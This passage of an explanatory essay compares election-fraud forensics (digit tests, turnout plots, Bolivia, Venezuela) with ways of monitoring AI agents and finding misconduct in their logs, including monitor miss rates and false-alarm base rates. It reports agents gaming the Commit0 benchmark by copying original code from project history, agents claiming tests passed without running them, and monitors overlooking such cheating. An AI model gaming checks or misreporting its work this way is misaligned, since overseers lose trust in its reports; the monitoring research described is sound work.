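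Companies sometimes compare a monitor's verdicts with those of a stronger AI model instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. This kind of comparison can cover far more conversations than people could read, but it cannot show what both systems missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

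The GovAI study of offline monitoring, a research fellowship project, concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well these systems work from what companies publish. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about them. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged planted attacks, but not how often those attacks got through the later filters to a person. The four out of five in its April update is a figure of this kind, but it covers only one of the two monitors. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every session that employees independently reported, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

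GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Publish the share of model output that monitors read in each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review.
3. Publish the share of those that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Publish how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make the planted attacks similar to the ones a misaligned model might really attempt.

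The figures in the second and third recommendations are only as reliable as the planted attacks, which is the reason for the fifth recommendation. The fifth is also the hardest to follow, because a company doesn't know what the attacks it has missed look like.

Outside evaluators could check some of this by working inside the AI developer, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes. They would test specific claims about the developer's monitors, including that they cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. That last claim needs checking because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents they watch.

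GovAI's five recommendations to companies don't include having people re-read a random sample of cleared sessions. Anthropic has done some reading of this kind. In April it reported that researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts before a model's release. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without relying on a model's scores, either at random, by searching for particular words or by other methods. They found few important misses. If they spent 40 hours at fifteen minutes per transcript and drew 40% of the transcripts at random, they would have read 64 random ones. Even if all 64 had been clean, this would rule out only miss rates above about 5%.

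## Statistical tests for suspicious vote counts and their false alarms

When officials refuse to open the ballot boxes, outsiders can search the published totals for anomalies, which are patterns that would be very unlikely in an honest election. To conclude that an anomaly is evidence of fraud, meaning a deliberate attempt to change the result, an analyst has to know what honest elections look like in that country and rule out innocent causes, such as a party with a regional stronghold or a clerk who rounds numbers.

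Researchers have developed four main families of test. Each assumes something different about honest elections, and most false alarms come from places where that assumption is wrong.

### Second digits and Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, such as city populations and company sales, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. It is easiest to understand for something that grows steadily. A $100 investment that doubles every year takes a year to get from $100 to $200 but less than two months to get from $900 to $1,000, so on a random day its value is much more likely to begin with a 1 than a 9.

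Vote counts don't follow the law in their first digits. If most precincts have about 1,000 voters and the race is close, most counts will begin with a 4 or a 5, whoever does the counting. Mebane (2006), in *Election Forensics*, therefore proposed testing the second digit. Under Benford's law, the chance that a number begins with the two digits *n* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*n*). To find how often the second digit should be 0, add up the chances for 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The first three are 4.1%, 2.1% and 1.4%, and all nine come to 12.0%. The same sum for the other digits gives these frequencies:

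| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

For each digit, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of precincts and divides by the expected number. With 1,000 precincts, 120 should have a second digit of 0. If 150 do, that digit adds 30²/120, or 7.5, to the total. When the expected frequencies are right, the total for all ten digits exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

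Mebane expects these frequencies in vote counts because of his simulations. When support for a candidate varied between precincts and voters or machines made a few mistakes, the second digits of the counts often had roughly these frequencies. In some simulations, changing a candidate's votes by 2% or 3% in precincts where the candidate was already strong was enough to trigger the test. Mebane later based his conclusions about fraud in Iran's 2009 presidential election partly on second digits.

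The American results in the 2006 paper are less encouraging. Florida lost tens of thousands of votes in 2000 because people marked too many candidates or the machines found no valid mark. Mebane ran 124 tests, one for each of the two main candidates in 62 counties. About six scores should have exceeded 16.9 by chance, and ten did. None reached 30.2, the higher threshold he used to account for running so many tests, and Palm Beach County, notorious for its confusing ballot, did not stand out. The highest scores in the country came from Los Angeles County, with 54.8 in 2000 and 70.2 in 2004. Mebane later wrote that no reasonable person believes there was massive fraud there.

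At least one alarm had a harmless explanation. In Davis County, Utah, John Kerry's votes in 2004 scored 42.6. Voters there could choose Kerry individually or tick a box for the whole Democratic ticket, and the published figure combined the two. Separately, the ticket votes scored 8.1 and the individual votes 17.0. *Baseline comparative analysis and review of election forensics*, a 2023 survey of the field, describes a study of German general elections that found scores of 37.9 in 1990 and 42.6 in 2005. That study used totals for whole electoral districts, which are larger than the precincts Mebane had in mind.

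Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, argue that the second-digit test is about as reliable as tossing a coin. They simulated two-candidate elections and then moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. They checked whether the average second digit differed significantly from 4.187, the value under Benford's law, rather than using the full score. With precincts of varying sizes, the check wrongly flagged 34% of the honest counts and missed 60% of the rigged ones.

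They also had a real case where they knew which vote was fraudulent. In November 2004, Ukraine's election commission declared Viktor Yanukovich the winner of a presidential run-off. Some of his strongholds reported turnout above 100%. An official in the president's office testified that the commission's count included 1.1 million votes that never reached the office's own computers, which were meant to receive the same returns. The Supreme Court ordered a new vote, and in December, with many more observers present, Viktor Yushchenko won by almost eight points. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, which makes the honest December vote look more suspicious than the rigged November one.

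Mebane (2011), in *Comment on “Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud”*, replied that the simulated votes came from bell-shaped distributions, which don't produce Benford digits, and that the Ukrainian figures were for whole counties. Both objections have some force, but neither applies to another of the critics' cases, from the Donetsk region in 2007, which used precinct counts. Officials took between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from one party and gave them to its ally, the Socialists, who needed 3% of the national vote to enter parliament. As much as 80% of the Socialists' total in the region was false, yet their average second digit was 4.08, closer to the Benford average of 4.187 than the 3.66 of the party that lost the votes.

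Mebane also conceded that a mean different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud, because the digits in an honest election depend on local politics, including how many people vote tactically. An analyst would first have to work out which digits to expect if that particular election were honest. Even then, Mebane considered it an open question in 2011 whether the test could detect fraud.

### Last digits and invented numbers

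The last digit of a vote count in the hundreds is nearly random. Whether a candidate gets 347 votes or 348 may depend on whether one person caught a bus, so all ten final digits should be about equally common. Beber and Scacco (2012) prove in *What the Numbers Say* that this holds for a very wide range of distributions, so their test needs much weaker assumptions than Mebane's. Its two main conditions are that the counts don't all fall within a very narrow range and that not too many are below 100.

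People who make up numbers find this kind of randomness hard to imitate. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 students were each asked to write down 25 digits in random order. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which has only an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) of happening with truly random digits. In other experiments people preferred 1, 2 and 3, and paying them to randomise well did not remove the biases. American investigators of scientific misconduct have found that final digits were unevenly distributed in data that researchers later admitted to falsifying, but evenly distributed in untainted data from the same studies.

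In Sweden's 2002 election, the final digits of the vote counts from nearly 6,000 wards were as evenly distributed as expected. Beber and Scacco then examined handwritten result sheets from Plateau state in Nigeria, where observers had reported that officials altered results in the 2003 presidential election. Far too many counts on these sheets ended in zero. If all final digits had been equally likely, the chance of such an uneven distribution in the total votes would have been below 1 in 10,000.

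Beber and Scacco argue that innocent rounding by tired officials doesn't explain the surplus of zeros. A rounded total usually won't equal the sum of the parties' votes, so rounding should have caused more addition errors, but the suspicious sheets had no more of them than the others. Beber and Scacco suggest that officials picked a round total first and then invented party votes to fit it. They also found a surplus of zeros in Senegal's disputed 2007 election but not in its 2000 election, which most people considered clean.

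This argument is reasonable, but it depends less on the laboratory evidence than it first appears to. People inventing numbers in the experiments usually avoided ending them with a zero. The experiments also led Beber and Scacco to expect a shortage of repeated digits, which the Nigerian sheets did not have. When they left out the counts ending in zero, the remaining last digits were not significantly uneven. The main evidence for fraud is therefore the excess of zeros, which is persuasive only if rounding can be ruled out. The evidence from Senegal helps rule it out, although observers from West African states judged the 2007 election there sufficiently free and transparent.

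The test can only detect counts that somebody invented by hand. The last digits will look ordinary if officials stuff a ballot box and then count it accurately, or if they make up the counts with a random-number generator.

### Turnout and the winner's share

Ballot stuffing leaves a different trace. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, and 600 of them vote, including 300 for the governing party. Turnout is 60% and the party's share is 50%. If officials add 200 ballots for the party, turnout rises to 80% and the party's share to 62.5%. When this happens at many stations, those with high turnout also tend to have high support for the winner.

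*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) plots every district or polling station in 11 countries by its turnout and the winner's percentage of the vote. In most countries the points form a single rounded cluster. In Russia and Uganda the cluster is smeared towards high turnout and a high percentage for the winner, and there is a second cluster where both are 100%. In Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, about 3,000 stations, with more than two million registered voters in total, reported 100% of the vote for United Russia.

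To estimate the extent of the fraud, Klimek and colleagues simulated elections with incremental fraud, in which officials move some votes from opponents and non-voters to the winner, and extreme fraud, in which they move almost all of them. The researchers tried every combination of rates for the two types, in steps of one percentage point, and kept the combination whose simulated plot best matched the plot of the real election.

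| Election | Units with incremental fraud | Units with extreme fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia, 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

Other evidence supports the Russian result. *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012) found that an improbably large number of the country's roughly 95,000 polling stations gave the winner a whole-number percentage. An official told to deliver 75% will report exactly 75.0%, which real votes rarely produce. (Very small stations are an exception, since a station with 20 voters can only report multiples of 5%.) It also found that results differed substantially between electronic and paper polling stations. In Ukraine, according to Deckert and colleagues, turnout tests and other older methods indicated between 1.5 and 3 million suspect votes in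 November 2004 and practically none in December. The second-digit test had wrongly ranked the December vote as the more suspicious of the two. The contrast is striking, even though two of the three critics had helped to develop the turnout tests.

The model assumes that stations without fraud scatter around one typical turnout and one typical level of support, which may not be true of real countries. Canada has two clusters because Quebec votes differently from the English-speaking provinces. Finland's cluster is stretched in two directions, which Klimek and colleagues attribute to a controversial party, the True Finns, drawing both its supporters and its opponents to the polls. They accept that such differences can distort the estimate of incremental fraud, but insist that they cannot explain the second cluster near 100%. That seems right for thousands of stations across a large country,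 but the argument would be less convincing for a few villages that all belong to one religious community.

In *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings*, Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner (2023) applied later versions of these tests and found large shifts between the two rounds of voting in remote areas. They estimated that President Erdoğan gained around 342,000 votes from these shifts, far less than his winning margin. Cheating is easiest to hide in remote areas, but voters there also differ from other voters in many ways, which could also explain the shifts.

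### eforensics and the number of fraudulent votes

The most ambitious method estimates the number of false votes. *Election Forensics* (Mebane 2024), a lecture for journalists, describes a model called eforensics that uses the number of registered voters, votes cast and votes for the leader in each precinct. Like Klimek's model, it sorts precincts into those with no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud. For each suspicious precinct, it also estimates how many votes were manufactured, meaning recorded for people who stayed at home, and how many were stolen from another candidate. The analyst can let normal turnout and support vary between provinces or counties, so a regional stronghold need not look like fraud.

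Adjusting for differences between provinces matters in the case of Uganda's 2011 election. Mebane replotted the results after removing these differences and labelled the pattern "Brittle Anomaly?". With the differences included, eforensics flagged 18% of polling stations, while Klimek's model found incremental fraud in 49%, though the two models also differ in other ways. Eforensics estimated about 313,000 fraudulent votes out of 7.9 million, too few to have changed the winner.

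Mebane checked the eforensics model against the decisions of election courts. In France in 2017, Mexico in 2006 and Uganda in 2006, the courts annulled results or upheld complaints more often in places where the model had estimated more fraud. This is better validation than the digit tests have. But annulments were rare (716 of Mexico's 130,788 ballot boxes), and courts often rule on breaches of procedure instead of false votes.

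Ohio in 2004 shows how badly the estimates can mislead if taken literally. The model flagged 1,929 of 11,364 precincts and estimated about 79,000 manufactured and 98,000 stolen votes for George W. Bush. Removing the manufactured votes and returning the stolen ones to other candidates would cut Bush's lead by as much as 276,000 votes, and he won the state, and with it the presidency, by fewer than 120,000. Yet an earlier study of Ohio by Mebane and Michael Herron, paid for by the losing party, had found strong evidence against widespread switching of votes from Kerry to Bush.

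The more likely explanation is that the model classified voter enthusiasm as fraud. A campaign that brings out many new supporters in its strongest precincts raises both turnout and its own share, just as ballot stuffing does. Mebane compared the flagged precincts with the locations of Ohio's megachurches, which could have mobilised Bush voters. Outside areas near majority-Black precincts, the model flagged 22% of the precincts close to a megachurch and 18% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to explain much. Mebane calls the estimates "valid but imperfect" and acknowledges that tactical voting and lost votes can make them ambiguous.

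### Bolivia in 2019

On 20 October 2019, Bolivians voted on whether to give President Evo Morales a fourth term. To avoid a run-off against Carlos Mesa, he needed either a majority or at least 40% of the vote and a ten-point lead. That evening the election authority stopped updating its quick, unofficial count. About 84% of the tally sheets were in, and Morales led by 7.9 points. When the updates resumed the next day, his lead was just over ten points, and in the official result it was 10.6.

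The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observers in the country, called the change drastic and hard to explain. Large protests followed. On 10 November the OAS published preliminary audit findings that questioned the result. The same day, the head of the armed forces urged Morales to step down, and Morales resigned. The full audit, published in December, also pointed to a sudden jump in Morales's share of the vote in the last 5% of the count.

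For the lead to grow from 7.9 to 10.6 points, the remaining 16% of the vote must have favoured Morales by about 25 points. That is suspicious only if the late votes came from the same sort of places as the early ones. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez showed in *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022) that the late votes did not. Sheets from rural areas and from some regions, where Morales was more popular, tended to arrive later. This accounted for most of the trend, which had begun well before the interruption.

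The jump in the last 5% turned out to be an artefact of the analysis. Idrobo and colleagues could reproduce it only by leaving out about 1,500 tally sheets that arrived late and using a smoothing method unsuited to finding jumps. The method estimates the value at a cut-off by averaging the points on one side of it. If a candidate's share rises steadily by one point for each further 1% of the count, the average over the 2% before the cut-off is one point too low, and the average over the 2% after it is one point too high. The analyst then sees a two-point jump in a share that rose smoothly.

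This does not prove that the election was clean. The OAS auditors also reported forged signatures on tally sheets and computer servers the authority had not disclosed, and an analysis of vote trends can't settle either allegation. Two other economists, Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, compared the votes counted before and after the interruption and still concluded there was fraud. But the vote trend that drew so much attention in the first days had a simple explanation, and the research was published more than two years after Morales had gone.

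### The United States in 2020

Late-counted votes raised suspicion in the United States a year later. Johnson (2021), in *Constraining Localized Vote Tampering in the 2020 US Presidential Election*, explains that Democrats were more likely to vote by mail and that officials in several important states tended to count mail ballots last. Donald Trump's early leads therefore shrank overnight, and some viewers concluded that someone was adding votes for Joe Biden. Others applied Benford's law to precinct counts, often without asking whether honest counts would follow it.

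In *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* (2021), Andrew Eggers, Haritz Garro and Justin Grimmer reviewed the most prominent statistical claims of fraud. They found that each supposed anomaly was either false or not unusual.

When Texas sued in the Supreme Court to overturn the 2020 presidential results in four states, its expert, the economist Charles Cicchetti, calculated that Biden had less than one chance in a quadrillion of winning them. Part of the calculation assumed that Biden had the same support in each state as Hillary Clinton had in 2016, so that any difference between their results had to be luck. With four or five million votes in each election, luck alone would typically change a candidate's share by only about 0.03 percentage points. A one-point swing is about thirty times that, so the calculated probability is practically zero. Such a result shows only that some people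 voted differently in 2020 than in 2016, and the same test would flag nearly every large election in history as fraudulent.

The economist John Lott looked for fraud by comparing absentee votes in neighbouring precincts on either side of a county border, where one county, such as Fulton in Georgia, had been accused of fraud. He reasoned that people who live across the street from each other should vote alike, so a difference might indicate fraud in the accused county's counting. Eggers and colleagues found that his result for Fulton depended on an arbitrary choice about which precinct in each pair to subtract from the other, and that the evidence of fraud disappeared when they used a method that did not depend on the order.

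Georgia's full hand count was far stronger evidence than any of these calculations for or against fraud. In his lecture, Mebane lists the claims that Eggers and colleagues examined under "nonsense".

Johnson tried to build a better test by predicting each county's result from 672 demographic variables and its votes in 2012 and 2016, then looking for counties that were far from the prediction. He found no conclusive evidence of fraud. The typical error was 1.5 percentage points, about the size of Biden's margins in the contested states, so the method could not confirm who had won them. When Johnson altered the data to imitate fraud in a few counties, the model measured the simulated fraud correctly in only some cases.

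### Anomalies as a guide for investigators

People who develop these tests mostly agree that an anomaly is not proof. Mebane wrote in 2006 that a significant second-digit result "is not in itself proof of fraud". He suggested giving every precinct some chance of a full manual recount, with a much higher chance for those with unusual digits. Johnson likewise says that a highly anomalous county deserves a closer look. Beber and Scacco add that a known test makes cheating harder, since officials can no longer write down whatever numbers come to mind.

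The strength of this defence depends on the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 counties have fraud, and a test flags 8 of those along with 5% of the honest ones. Investigators would have about 58 counties to visit and would find fraud in 14% of them. That rate is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but it would help someone decide where to look, because counties picked at random would have fraud only 1% of the time. With the error rates that Deckert and colleagues found in their simulations, the test would flag 4 of the fraudulent counties and about 337 honest ones. Investigators would then find fraud in 1.2% of the counties they visited, which is barely better than picking counties at random. Mebane disputes those simulations, but anyone who recommends a test as a guide for investigators ought to show that it does clearly better than chance.

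The defence also assumes that an investigation follows and that people wait for it, but people in Bolivia didn't wait. In many countries where fraud is most likely, the people who would have to open the ballot boxes are themselves under suspicion.

### Venezuela in 2024

On the night of Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González. Caracas Chronicles' *What are the Chances that Maduro Actually Won?* (2024) lists the council's figures: 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the other candidates, out of 10,058,774 votes.

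Maduro's announced share was 51.2%. Exactly 51.2% of the total vote is 5,150,092.3, which rounds to his official count. The other two official counts also match one-decimal percentages of the total, rounded to the nearest vote: 44.2% is 4,445,978.1, and 4.6% is 462,703.6. With this total, counts that match a one-decimal percentage are about 10,059 votes apart, so the probability of a candidate's count matching by chance is roughly 1 in 10,000. For two candidates it is roughly 1 in 100 million, and the third count is then determined by the other two.

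This anomaly is much clearer than any the digit tests produce, because detecting it requires no theory of how Venezuelans vote. The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview reported in Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, said that manipulation was a plausible explanation and chance was not. But 1 in 100 million is the probability that a genuine count would happen to look like this, not the probability that Maduro won, which is what the headline in Caracas Chronicles asked about. Someone could also have innocently taken correct percentages that were already rounded and multiplied them by the total to fill in a missing column. The rounding shows that the published votes were almost certainly not a direct count, but it doesn't show who won.

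The oddity was also gone from the council's second bulletin, five days later. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the Colombian election observation group MOE, gives that bulletin's figures as 6,408,844 votes for Maduro out of 12,335,883. His share was 51.9529%, with no sign of rounding. An analyst who had seen only the second bulletin would have found nothing wrong with it.

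Paper records provided much stronger evidence. *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) explains how the system works. A voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a slip, which the voter checks and puts in a box. When voting ends, each machine prints a tally sheet of its totals, and the candidates' witnesses may keep copies. Poll workers are then supposed to open about half of the boxes, chosen at random on the spot, and count the slips by hand in front of the witnesses. If someone had rigged the machines, the slips would not match the sheets.

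The opposition collected tally sheets from about 83% of the machines and put them online. The sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro. If the missing machines were of average size, they served roughly 3.7 million registered voters. Even if all of those voters had chosen Maduro, González would still have won.

The remaining question is whether the sheets were genuine. The opposition's result seemed surprising. Kronick points out that it implied more votes for González than Hugo Chávez won in 2012, although about a fifth of Venezuelans had since emigrated. Someone looking only for anomalies might have wrongly suspected the opposition. But to forge the sheets, the opposition would have had to invent results for about 25,000 machines, and the government had the originals and could have exposed any forgery by publishing them. Venezuelan law requires the council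 to publish the results for each machine, and it had done so in nearly every election for twenty years, but it never published them for this one. *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) reports that a United Nations panel examined a sample of the opposition's sheets and found that they had the security features of official ones.

The statistical evidence was secondary to the paper tally sheets. Mebane ran eforensics on the opposition's data, and LatinAmerican Post's *Statistical Analysis of Electoral Fraud Allegations in Venezuela's 2024 Presidential Election* reports that it flagged 2 of 24,532 voting tables and an estimated 58 votes out of more than 10 million. The margin of error included zero. A skilled forger could have produced equally clean results, so this finding would mean little without the tally sheets. Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues (2024)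 had also prepared an independent count, described in *Alta Vista PPA*. They divided polling stations into seven groups, from the most favourable to the opposition to the most favourable to the government, and planned to estimate the national result from a sample of stations in each. The published estimate gave González about two-thirds of the vote, close to the figure from the tally sheets.

The same paper trail has supported the government in the past. Maduro won the 2013 election by only 1.5 points, and the opposition alleged fraud. Officials extended the hand count to every box, and the slips matched the machines except for a tiny number that were missing. In 2017, opposition witnesses in the state of Bolívar had tally sheets that did not match the official results for governor. Kronick treats the 2013 count as confirming a disputed result and the 2017 tally sheets as exposing fraud.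 An anomaly test can't confirm a result, because finding nothing unusual in the totals does not show that they are true.

*Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) treats the fraud in Venezuela as established and examines why the government acted as it did. It develops a theory of what happens when an authoritarian government learns the results before the opposition does. Venezuela's voting system limits that advantage, at least for individual machines, because each machine prints its tally sheet before it sends anything to the electoral council. A witness at the polling station can therefore know that machine's result before the council does.

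## Looking for anomalies in agent logs

Election analysts have to assume what normal results look like, because they can't rerun an election to see what honest counts from the same voters would have been. But a company that runs AI agents can give the same task to a hundred agents, or to two different models, and compare what they do. Its logs are also far more detailed than a table of vote totals. Whether an election test is useful on those logs depends on why it works for elections.

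### Which election tests have a reason to work

The last-digit test relies on people being bad at inventing random numbers. But most numbers in an agent's log are counts or measurements made by software, such as the length of a session or the number of files changed. An agent that reads a colleague's email without permission does not change the pattern of last digits in those numbers. The test might be useful when an agent makes up figures, such as the results of an experiment it never ran. However, the evidence that some digits are overused comes from experiments on people, and a language model may overuse different digits or none. Someone would have to measure this for each new model before using the test.

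Second-digit tests are no more promising. Session lengths might follow Benford's law, since they range from seconds to days, but there is no obvious reason sessions with violations would deviate from it. Without new evidence, a company that ran digit tests on its logs would not know what an alarm meant.

The test that plots turnout against the winner's share is more likely to work on agent logs. Ballot stuffing raises both turnout and the winner's share, and cheating on a task can similarly make an agent both more successful and faster. But easy tasks have the same effect, so a batch of them could produce a second cluster, as Quebec did on Canada's plot. Comparing agents on the same task rules out easy tasks as the explanation.

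Bolivia's late votes show how comparing unlike groups can mislead. For example, agents that run at night may delete far more files than daytime agents because companies schedule clean-up jobs at night.

### How Hodoscope compares groups of agents

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that helps people find misconduct nobody has thought to look for. The user first sorts sessions into groups, such as one group for each model that attempted the same tasks. The tool then works as follows:

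1. It splits every session into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its probable purpose. It leaves out the names of files and projects.
3. Another model turns each description into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
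4. The tool uses those lists to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
5. For each group, it measures how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. It colours the areas with a positive difference red.
6. A person opens some of the actions in the red areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

The second step keeps the map from grouping actions by project. When two agents read part of a file in different projects, both actions get the description "Read a range of lines from a source file", so they end up side by side on the map.

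The difference for group *g* at point *p* is Δ(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *f̄*(*p*), where *f* is the group's density and *f̄* is the average density of the other groups. If a small area contains 5% of one model's actions and, on average, 1% of each other model's actions, it will be red for the first model.

The tool can also list actions for a reviewer to read. It starts with the action from the area where the group is most over-represented. It then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Actions very similar to one already listed get low scores, which keeps the reviewer from reading near-duplicates.

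A red area may not indicate misconduct, since one model may prefer a different way of searching for a bug. A violation can also appear in a harmless part of the map. The second line of each description is a guess at the agent's purpose, so if an agent made a forbidden deletion look like routine maintenance, the deletion might be grouped with actual maintenance.

### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a test of programming ability. The testers remove code from existing software libraries, and agents have to write it again. But they had left each project's history in place, including the original code, so an agent could find and copy it.

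Zhong and colleagues did not know this when they ran Hodoscope on sessions from 15 models. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of actions that searched the project history stood out. The researchers opened at most 12 actions and understood what was happening in less than ten minutes. They told the test's maintainers, who removed the history and rescored the models.

| Model | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
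|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. In that case, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks after the fix and the other models lost two each. One model could lose two tasks by bad luck, but all five models are unlikely to. MiniMax-M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Before the fix, it had combined a high score with a short running time. Ballot stuffing similarly affects two measures at once, turnout and vote share.

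An automated monitor might have missed this. Agents had exploited a similar flaw in SWE-bench, another programming test, and Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action without the rest of its session. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem after they described the flaw. A single action without context is weak evidence of how often monitors fail, but it shows that a monitor can overlook misconduct that nobody has described to it.

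People can add what they find with Hodoscope to a monitor's instructions, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors and allowed each to flag 5% of honest sessions. GPT-4.1 then caught 43.7% of the cheating, up from 36.3%. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, caught 58.0%, down from 86.0%, perhaps because it focused on the examples and missed other kinds of cheating.

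### How much reading the tool saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the savings by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misconduct. Besides Commit0, they used two tests with known problems, ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench. ImpossibleBench contains programming tasks that no agent can pass honestly, and they compared GPT-5's behaviour on these with its behaviour on the normal versions. On SWE-bench, they compared the model iQuest-Coder with four others.

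| Test | Share of the group's actions that were misconduct | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

Reviewers therefore had 6 to 23 times less to read. But the counts cover only the group where the misconduct occurred. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect on Commit0 would have had to look at all of them.

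The comparison between groups also mattered less than the tool's design would suggest. When the researchers removed it and favoured the densest parts of the map, the first case came up at position 1 on Commit0 and 4 on SWE-bench, almost as early as before. The reviewer had to read far more only on ImpossibleBench, about 62 actions on average, though this varied widely between trials. Looking for actions that did not fit the other models' usual patterns worked worse. On SWE-bench, this method took 87 actions to reach the first case, three times as many as reading at random, even though the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers.

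The misconduct in these tests was common, which is a bigger limitation for monitoring a live fleet. Even the rarest kind made up more than 1% of the group's actions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a violation in a single session may not form a visible cluster.

Processing the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35. At that price, processing a week of 50 million sessions with 200 actions each would cost around $30 million, while a random sample of 10,000 sessions would cost about $6,000. Cheaper models produced similar results in the researchers' tests, so a company could probably spend less.

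### Searching logs that have no natural groups

In ordinary use, customers set different tasks, so a company may have no obvious groups to compare. Some researchers therefore use language models to build a list of behaviours from the logs. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a method that social scientists use to analyse interviews. One AI agent labels what happens in each session, a second groups the labels into categories, and a third merges those with the categories from earlier batches. The process stops when new batches add almost nothing.

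The researchers tried this on more than 7,500 sessions from six sources. For three of the sources, experts had already listed how agents failed, and the method recovered between 73% and 91% of the listed kinds of failure, as judged by another language model. It also found kinds that the experts had not listed, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

*TraceDance* (2026) applies a similar idea to about 250,000 real sessions. A fast model searched 20,000 of them for possibly undesirable behaviour, and a stronger model grouped the findings. People then reviewed the recurring groups and kept 28, including one for agents that claim a program passed its tests when they never ran them.

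Both methods are best at finding common behaviour. If 1 session in 100,000 contains a particular violation, a set of 2,000 sessions has only a 2% chance of including such a session. The list of categories will look complete long before the violation appears.

Monitors can also search logs without reading any text. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues reduced each session to 16 features, including its duration, its number of steps and the amount of text the model processed. A clustering program then flagged sessions in small or sparse clusters. It classified 85% of sessions correctly in one dataset and 83% in another. The best program trained on labelled examples classified 98% and 95% correctly.

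Those percentages would not hold for a real fleet. In the second dataset, 573 of the 894 sessions were anomalous, so a program that flagged every session would have been right 64% of the time. Pathak and colleagues also counted a session as anomalous if it used any tool more than once, which most coding sessions do. Their results imply that the clustering program wrongly flagged 7 of the 49 normal sessions in the second test, or about 14%. In a fleet where nearly every session is normal, that error rate matters far more than overall accuracy.

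### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them contain a violation. A detector that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 would be real. At fifteen minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 32 people working full time.

A better catch rate would hardly change this, because even a detector that caught every violation would give reviewers only one more real alarm every ten days. The result depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, as the table shows for a detector that still catches 99% of violations.

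| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 110 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 1 in 2 |

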